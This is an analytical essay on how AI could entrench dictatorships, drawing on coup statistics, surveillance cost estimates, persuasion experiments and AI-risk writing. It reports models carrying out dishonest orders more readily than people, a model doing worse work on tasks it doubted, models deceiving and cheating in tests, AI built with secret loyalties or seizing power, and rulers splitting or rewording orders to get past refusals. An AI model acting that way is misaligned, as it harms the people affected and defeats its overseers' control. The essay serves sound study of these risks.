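Dictators have more reason than elected leaders to fear competent subordinates. A general who can win a war can also lead a coup, and a clever intelligence chief knows which rivals are worth joining. So dictators often promote people too weak or too dull to replace them, and govern badly as a result. Political scientists call this the loyalty–competence trade-off. In Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin's model of it, published in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), a competent adviser is dangerous because he can tell which plots are likely to succeed, and therefore when betraying the ruler would benefit him.

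A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the trade-off works. Suppose an able minister's work is worth 10 units a year to the ruler and a mediocre one's is worth 6. The able minister has a 5 per cent chance each year of overthrowing the ruler, compared with 1 per cent for the mediocre one, and the ruler values staying in power at 200 units:

| Who does the work | Value of the work | Expected loss from betrayal | Net value |
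|---|---|---|---|
| Able minister | 10 | 5% × 200 = 10 | 0 |
| Mediocre minister | 6 | 1% × 200 = 2 | 4 |

The ruler chooses the mediocre minister. If losing power meant a loss of only 50 units, perhaps because a deposed ruler could retire safely, the able minister would be the better choice, at 7.5 against 5.5. This is one reason democracies can risk appointing more talented ministers.

*The AI Autocrat*, by the political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), begins with Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor who ran onto the set of a Russian news programme in March 2022 with a sign against the war in Ukraine. They argue that a dictator could use AI to watch people like her more closely or to replace them. In the calculation above, closer watching reduces the able minister's chance of success, while replacement gives the ruler competent work without a minister.

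### Watching the officials

China has tried the first option. Its Zero Trust system compared records in more than 150 government databases to find corrupt officials, and flagged about 8,700 officials for offences such as embezzlement and nepotism. In 2019 the *South China Morning Post* reported that researchers had tested it in 30 counties and cities. The system looked for signs such as unusual property transfers, and could check satellite images to see whether a village had built a road it had been paid to build.

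Local governments began to switch the system off that year. Gunitsky thinks it "probably worked too well" and that the officials it monitored pushed for its removal, as Soviet ministries had done with Glushkov's network. Another problem was that the system could not show why it had flagged someone, so investigators still had to find the evidence themselves.

Chinese officials cannot block every attempt to police them. The Communist Party's own inspectors reported punishing about 889,000 people in 2024, roughly a hundred times as many as Zero Trust had flagged in several years. The leadership was willing to discipline officials, but through inspectors who answered to it. Perhaps it also preferred to choose whom to pursue. A program that flags every official with an unexplained house will flag the leadership's allies as well as its enemies, and someone then has to decide what to do about them.

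Zero Trust was also a trial that local governments could end. A system run from the capital might be harder to stop if the country's leader insisted on it. The UAE has far fewer officials to watch than China, and its cabinet has already approved a system for checking that ministries carry out decisions.

### Replacing them

Machines already do some of the work that rulers used to entrust to people. Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian state network RT, has said that some of its presenters are not real people. Listing the advantages, she said, "They won't get arrested, and the police won't search their homes." They also can't protest on air. Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials or slightly more.

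The UAE's first services are a poor test of this option because coups usually come from soldiers, guards and members of the ruling family, whom the plan would not replace. The clerks who renew passports cannot overthrow a ruler, but they can slow down a bad policy or warn the people it will affect. *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* describes such officials as democracy's "quiet sentinels". AI agents could remove this weaker check long before they made a ruler safe from the army.

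Gunitsky and Schneier's main objection is that replacing officials creates a new dependence on the engineers who build, repair and retrain the AI systems. A ruler cannot judge whether these engineers are working honestly, and they decide which threats the ruler sees. During a revolt, they could delay an alert by a few hours or let a recognition system fail, and nobody in the palace would know it was deliberate. Gunitsky and Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the Roman emperors' guards, who sometimes decided who would be emperor.

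Russia has treated its engineers as too important to lose. When many left after the invasion of Ukraine, the government gave those who stayed subsidised mortgages, exempted them from conscription and stopped taxing their companies. A few engineers may be enough to run a system, but the government could not know which ones it would need, so it had to offer these benefits to all of them.

This objection shows that AI does not remove the risk of betrayal, but a dictator only needs it to reduce that risk. In the invented example, suppose AI does work worth 10 units and the engineers have a chance *p* of bringing the ruler down each year. The ruler does better with AI than with the mediocre minister if

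10 − 200*p* > 4, or *p* < 3%.

So the ruler would gain even if the engineers were almost three times as dangerous as the mediocre minister. The ruler could also reduce the danger by hiring two teams to check each other's work. But misjudging the engineers could be fatal. A dictator who has governed for twenty years knows roughly how generals plot, but may have no idea what to look for in software. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, for instance, warns that people could build AI with secret loyalties.

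Gunitsky expects rulers to still need engineers for the foreseeable future, but mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced the systems would soon run themselves. If they also repaired and retrained themselves, a ruler would need fewer engineers, but it would become even harder to find out what the systems were doing.

### Renting from abroad

Most dictatorships cannot build the most advanced AI themselves, so they will also depend on foreign companies. The UAE calls FedAI "sovereign", but its first partners include Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud, according to *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026). *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle, Amazon Web Services and Accenture are helping to train federal employees. OpenAI and Oracle are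 to operate the giant data centre that OpenAI is helping to build in Abu Dhabi.

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used an export-control order to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic responded by shutting them off for everyone, and access returned only after the department lifted the controls on 30 June. A government that relied on either model to handle residence permits or advise its cabinet would have had to switch to another model immediately or go back to using people.

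The UAE seems to want some protection against this. It aims to run at least 90 per cent of its agents on secure government infrastructure, which would keep data under its control. This would help less if a supplier withdrew the licence for a model or stopped updating it. The government could avoid that problem by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These tend to be less capable than the best commercial models, but tasks such as renewing a passport do not require the best model.

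Depending on foreigners can make a ruler safer at home. Gunitsky points out that rulers have long hired foreign guards, since outsiders have few local allies to plot with. In 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince, who is now the UAE's president, paid an American contractor's company about half a billion dollars to create a battalion of foreigners that could put down revolts. An American software company is also unlikely to try to take power. But relying on one gives Washington influence over the government, which a close ally may accept more readily than a country under American sanctions.

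### Would a machine refuse a wrongful order?

Replacing officials with machines removes a check only if the machines are more obedient. Nils Köbis and colleagues examined this in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, reported in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (*Nature*, September 2025). Most of the studies used a game in which people saw a die roll and earned more money for reporting a higher number, so they could gain by lying.

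About 95 per cent of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Among those who had to let a program report for them, about 75 per cent were honest when they gave it explicit rules, such as what to report after a two. That fell to roughly 12 to 16 per cent when they only had to choose a goal, on a scale from maximum accuracy to maximum profit. Setting a goal let people benefit from a lie without spelling it out.

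Later studies compared how often people and language models carried out dishonest orders. Participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, and the researchers gave them to other people and to models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the instructions called for cheating as much as possible, people complied in roughly 25 to 40 per cent of cases, and the models in roughly 60 to 95 per cent, depending on the model and the task. A second game, about reporting income for tax, gave similar results. Warnings in the models' instructions reduced the cheating. The most effective warnings explicitly forbade the particular lie, but even these usually did not eliminate the cheating.

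Lying about a die roll for a small bonus is very different from deporting a family, and companies have since replaced these models. Some newer models may be less compliant. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models did worse work on tasks it had ethical doubts about.

People in real bureaucracies may also obey more than people in experiments, because they have jobs to lose. Dutch clerks marked Jews' cards with a "J", and Australian officials kept Robodebt going despite their doubts. Human officials are a weaker check than the *Nature* study suggests.

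But human officials differ from one another, and this can protect people even when most officials obey. Suppose an unlawful order has to pass through 20 officials, each of whom has a 10 per cent chance of refusing or leaking it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 comply is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. In practice officials copy one another, so the real figure would be higher. Twenty copies of the same model are much more alike, so if one accepts an instruction, the others probably will too.

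The similarity could work against a ruler if a foreign company had trained the model to refuse such orders, since every copy might then refuse at once. But a ruler who has the model's weights can retrain it to be more compliant, which is fairly cheap. Without the weights, a ruler can still test the order in private, reword it or split it into harmless-looking steps, and put it into effect only once the model complies. Testing a human official this way is much riskier, because the official may remember the question and tell someone.

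## The argument that AI could make a dictatorship permanent

If AI systems carried out every order, a ruler would have less to fear from soldiers and officials who might change sides. Some writers conclude that such a regime could last for ever. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Past tyrannies ended through revolt, defection by insiders, a change of ruler, economic failure or defeat by a foreign power.
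2. AI could close each of these routes.
3. A tyranny with advanced AI could therefore last indefinitely.

In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Clare (2024) thinks AI could give a regime a decisive military and economic lead, find dissenters, and preserve the regime's aims after its founder dies. He considers this outcome unlikely, but bad enough to take seriously.

### From Caplan to Amodei

The economist Bryan Caplan made an early version of the argument in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He was struck by how much a regime's treatment of its people depended on succession. In highlights from the chapter, posted on Econlib in 2005, he noted that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao.

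In a passage he quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He lowered this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if only one country remained. He admitted these were guesses, but he clearly thought foreign rivals were the main protection against such a government.

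The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-edited the book, later described a hypothetical "high-tech panopticon" in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" that transmits sound and video, and AI would look for suspicious behaviour and alert human officers. At $140 a person, according to the news report *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity*, the tags would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's output.

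Bostrom asked how humanity could survive if one person could kill billions, for instance with an engineered virus. A passage quoted in a discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* calls protection against such catastrophes "a considerable reason" for surveillance and global governance, but Bostrom also discussed the dangers of both. Caplan had already warned that people who turn to world government to prevent catastrophes might make totalitarianism more likely.

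Dario Amodei of Anthropic brought the argument to a much larger audience with a 20,000-word essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Fortune (2026) dates to 26 January. He assumes AI that is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies. He worries most about four tools:

- autonomous weapons, such as swarms of armed drones that could follow every citizen
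- surveillance that reads all electronic communication and lists everyone who disagrees with the government
- propaganda from a personal AI agent that gets to know its user over years
- strategic advice from a "virtual Bismarck", which could also help a ruler use the other three

Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds it "curious" that the companies come last. The ranking suits Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories. The Decoder reports that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, and that others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract. These interests are a reason to check Amodei's argument carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong.

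### How dictators fall

The political scientist Milan Svolik counted how dictators lost power in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012). He found 303 who fell by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008:

| What removed the dictator | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
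| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

AI would therefore have to prevent coups above all. But these figures are about individual rulers, and a coup often replaces one dictator with another. So it matters whether the claim is that one ruler could stay in power, that one regime could, or that people could remain under tyranny even as regimes change.

"Indefinitely" is also a very demanding word. If a regime has the same chance *p* of falling every year, its chance of lasting *t* years is (1 − *p*)^*t*:

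| Chance of falling each year | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

Removing most of the dangers a dictatorship faces would not make it permanent. If a regime faces five separate dangers, each with a 1 per cent chance of ending it in any year, and AI removes four of them, the regime still has an even chance of falling within 69 years. The remaining risk could fall over time, however, because a regime that survives its first decades may have killed or exiled everyone who could replace it.

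North Korea has lasted since 1948 without advanced AI. It survived a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people, and power has passed from father to son twice. It has had Chinese support and, more recently, nuclear weapons. Its history suggests that economic failure does not reliably end a tyranny, and that a regime does not need advanced AI to close off several of the ways out. It also makes it more plausible that AI could help dictatorships last for several generations, which is a weaker claim than that AI could make them permanent.

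### The price of reading everything

Surveillance is the tool closest to existing technology. AI companies charge for text by the token, which is a word or part of a word, and 10,000 tokens are about 7,500 English words. Take a country of 300 million people, and assume that the government collects 10,000 tokens a day of what each person writes and says:

300 million × 10,000 = 3 trillion tokens a day

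In 2025 several companies charged about 10 cents per million input tokens for small models. At that price, reading everything would cost $300,000 a day, or about $110 million a year. This is roughly 37 cents per person, compared with Bostrom's $140. One of the best models of late 2025 cost $5 per million tokens, which would raise the total to about $5.5 billion a year, or $18 per person, and a large state could afford even this.

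Human readers would be far more expensive. Someone who takes half an hour to read 7,500 words can cover 16 people in an eight-hour day, so the state would need almost 19 million readers. The Stasi's 91,000 staff would have been far too few to read that much from everyone even in East Germany, a much smaller country.

The estimate leaves out the cost of microphones, transcription, storage and video, and some messages would be encrypted. Even so, the cost of reading messages no longer protects most people from surveillance. But the police would face the same calibration dilemma as before, and they would need people willing to act on the model's output.

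### Can AI change what people believe?

A ruler who could make everyone loyal would have little need for police. Amodei expects that much more powerful models could "essentially" brainwash many people after being embedded in their lives for years. Models are already more persuasive than people in conversation.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and human persuaders argue for British policies in text chats with volunteers. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 percentage points, and AI shifted it 4.6 points more. In another experiment, AI was over three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give part of a £1 bonus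 to Save the Children.

AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from the number of claims it makes, which was about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, which would help a propagandist.

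But five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again. Its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

Amodei's scenario involves an assistant that people use every day. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to this. The 3,160 American voters in the study first had four weeks to get used to a chatbot. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, whenever the subject could come up naturally. At the end, some of the other participants had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

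| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Change on a scale of three questions | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |

The change of 1 point is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Covert persuasion seems to have failed largely because basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had had a conversation that mentioned it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's chatbot, but by the end the subject had still never come up for 40 per cent of the group. The weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was growing.

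Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with open conversations probably overestimate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot make its users discuss politics. A dictator can force people to do so. Officials in Xinjiang forced detainees to study politics, and a government could require every pupil and employee to spend an hour a week with a persuasive AI. The effects fade, so the government would have to repeat the sessions, and neither experiment tested whether repetition would make people more convinced or just make them stop listening. Participants in the experiments could also look for other opinions, which a dictator would try to prevent.

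So the evidence supports useful propaganda, not brainwashing. Dictators can also manage without sincere belief, as East Germany's rulers did for decades.

### What an autonomous weapon replaces

Anthropic argues that authoritarian rule has always been limited by its need for human enforcers, and that powerful AI may remove this need. But soldiers and police do several jobs for a dictator, and AI could take over some much sooner than others.

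An autonomous drone could replace the soldier who fires on a crowd. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that the drones in Ukraine were not yet fully autonomous, but he expects powerful AI to make them so. Most of the work of repression is more routine, such as searching flats, questioning suspects, guarding prisons and repairing drones. A regime with autonomous weapons would still need people for much of this work until robots became far more capable, but fewer of those people would have to be willing to kill. In a crisis, that could decide whether the regime survives. Iran's government survived the uprising of January 2026 because enough armed men obeyed it. With reliable autonomous weapons, it would not have had to depend on their obedience.

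Autonomous weapons could also make coups easier. Plotters must win over many officers to take over an ordinary army, and any of those officers might report the plot. With an army of drones, they might need only the access codes, or help from the engineers who install its updates. Amodei worries about too few "fingers on the button" because a handful of people could then use the weapons without anyone else's agreement. One of those people might use them against the ruler.

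*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could help people seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is loyal to one person. Developers could build secret loyalty to themselves into systems that the army later buys. A few people at an AI company or in a government could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup. All three could help someone overthrow a democracy, and the last two could also help someone overthrow a dictator. The threat of coups is therefore a weak reason to expect one ruler to last for ever, but it gives citizens little hope of freedom.

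### A ruler who never dies

Even a dictator who survives every plot will eventually die, and his successors may have different values. The overview *Stable totalitarianism* lists this "value drift" as one of the things that ended past regimes, along with outside forces and internal resistance. Stalin's successors, for example, wanted to stay in power but did not want to live in constant fear of arrest.

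Clare suggests that a regime could prevent such changes by encoding its ideology in a lasting AI system. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) explains how this might work. Computers can keep many copies of a program, compare them and repair any copy that differs from the rest. An AI system could therefore keep exactly the same goals for as long as people or machines maintained the hardware. People could also ask it how those goals apply to situations the regime's founder never imagined, which they cannot do with a book of the founder's speeches.

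This could preserve a record of what the founder wanted, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will obey. If the founder's children control the data centre, they can retrain the system or switch it off, as Stalin's successors set aside his methods while keeping his party. The system could rule after the founder's death only if it also controlled the weapons and the people who maintain it. It would then be the ruler, and the founder would have had to trust it with this power while still alive.

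### Institutions that no longer need people

People could also lose control of their governments without anyone seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments, economies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work. According to the paper, this dependence may matter even more than votes and consumer choices, the visible means of control. It is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

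Governments rely on their citizens in three main ways. Citizens pay taxes on their work, serve as soldiers and police who could refuse orders, and write, interpret and apply the law. AI could reduce all three kinds of dependence at once. If a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on work, a strike by half the workforce would reduce its revenue by 40 per cent. If AI companies later paid most of the taxes and work brought in only 10 per cent, the same strike would reduce its revenue by 5 per cent.

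This could happen without anyone planning it, because companies that keep people in charge may lose customers to companies that don't, and governments may fear falling behind other countries. Taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income would keep people out of poverty, but it would also leave them dependent on a state that no longer needs them. Mowshowitz also expects people to lose this leverage, and doubts that any redistribution of wealth could prevent it.

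Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil and so depend less on their citizens. The comparison supports only part of their argument. Citizens of the rich Gulf monarchies have little political power, but many receive generous benefits. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong. A state that doesn't need its people may still serve them, at least while custom, elections or the ruler's fear of unrest gives it a reason to. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that AI, unlike oil, could remove even the fear of unrest.

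The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out conflict. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways in which one loss of influence leads to another, but nothing that counteracts these losses, such as a political movement that grows as more people lose their jobs. He also argues that people will react to what they expect AI to do, and that the greatest disruption may come before the technology does. This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but a society can fight over AI and still end up with institutions that don't need people, especially if the movement against AI starts after workers have lost most of their bargaining power.

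Gradual disempowerment is closer to the fear that nobody is in control than to the fear of a single ruler. It could still lead to a dictatorship, because fewer people would be able to resist a leader who gained control of the state.

### Rivals, disobedient machines and slow institutions

The most obvious objection to the claim that a dictatorship could be permanent is that other countries would still exist. Rival powers can defeat a regime in war, shelter its opponents and show its people that life could be better. Many East Germans knew about life in the West, and they had a way out once Hungary opened its border.

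Amodei replies that powerful AI might find nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that warn of an attack, so nuclear weapons might no longer deter a country with much better AI. He adds that each generation of AI could help build the next, and a small lead might grow until nobody could catch up. Even if no country pulled ahead, he argues, the world could divide into rival dictatorships, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, each able to repress its own people.

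The last reply is the most convincing because it does not depend on a runaway lead. North Korea's neighbours include some of the world's richest democracies, but they have not freed its people. Rival states make a permanent world government much less likely, as Caplan's estimates imply, but they may do little for the citizens of a nuclear-armed dictatorship.

A ruler might also fail to control the AI. Amodei describes AI models as unpredictable and difficult to control, and says that Anthropic has seen models deceive people and cheat in tests. A dictator who distrusts generals would have good reason to distrust an AI cleverer than all of them, and the engineers who maintain it. Using AI systems to monitor each other might not solve the problem, since systems with similar training may fail in the same way. If the AI took power for itself, the dictator's rule would end, but the population might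 be no freer and might not survive.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan object that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. They also see a growing gap between tasks whose answers can be checked and more open-ended ones. Governing a country is mostly open-ended. The slow start of the UAE's plan supports their view so far.

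Slow change would give democracies time to prepare, but a dictatorship might not stay weak once it had adapted. A government that cares little about mistakes can also make some changes quickly. Xinjiang's police were using their platform to send thousands of people to camps within about a year of the contractor announcing that it had won the work.

### Safeguards and their limits

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI developers and governments to audit AI systems for hidden loyalties, make government AI follow the law instead of one person's orders, and give several institutions access to the most capable systems. Amodei wants democracies to ban AI for domestic mass surveillance and propaganda, and suggests that branches of government other than the executive might help oversee autonomous weapons.

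These measures would make it harder to overthrow a democracy, as long as courts and legislatures can enforce them. They offer little protection under an established dictator, because a dictator who writes the law also controls any AI that follows it. The protections therefore have to be in place while soldiers and officials can still refuse to help remove them.

To counter existing dictatorships, Amodei mainly recommends denying China advanced chips and the equipment to make them, which he calls perhaps the most important single step. This could slow the development of the best models and of the weapons they might design, but it would do much less against surveillance. If one chip running a small model can read 20,000 tokens a second, fewer than 2,000 chips could read the 3 trillion tokens in the example above in a day, and China already has far more chips than that.

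He also wants democracies to use AI to defend themselves and weaken autocracies from within. This is reasonable if a hostile power is building the same weapons, but it adds to the danger he ranks second, that democratic governments will turn such weapons on their own people. He hopes an international taboo will help, and suggests treating some uses of AI for repression as crimes against humanity. A taboo might discourage companies from selling the tools and officials from using them. It would have less effect on a ruler who expects never to lose power and so never to stand trial.

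Kulveit and colleagues propose measures against the slower danger of gradual disempowerment, such as requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and building AI delegates to represent people's interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs companies, the more they will try to get around it. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment.

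A country that keeps people in charge might lose ground to countries that don't, so Kulveit and colleagues think such measures need international coordination. Caplan's warning applies to that coordination. An agreement between independent countries may be too weak to stop one from cheating, but a world authority strong enough to stop every country would leave no rivals if a dictator took it over.
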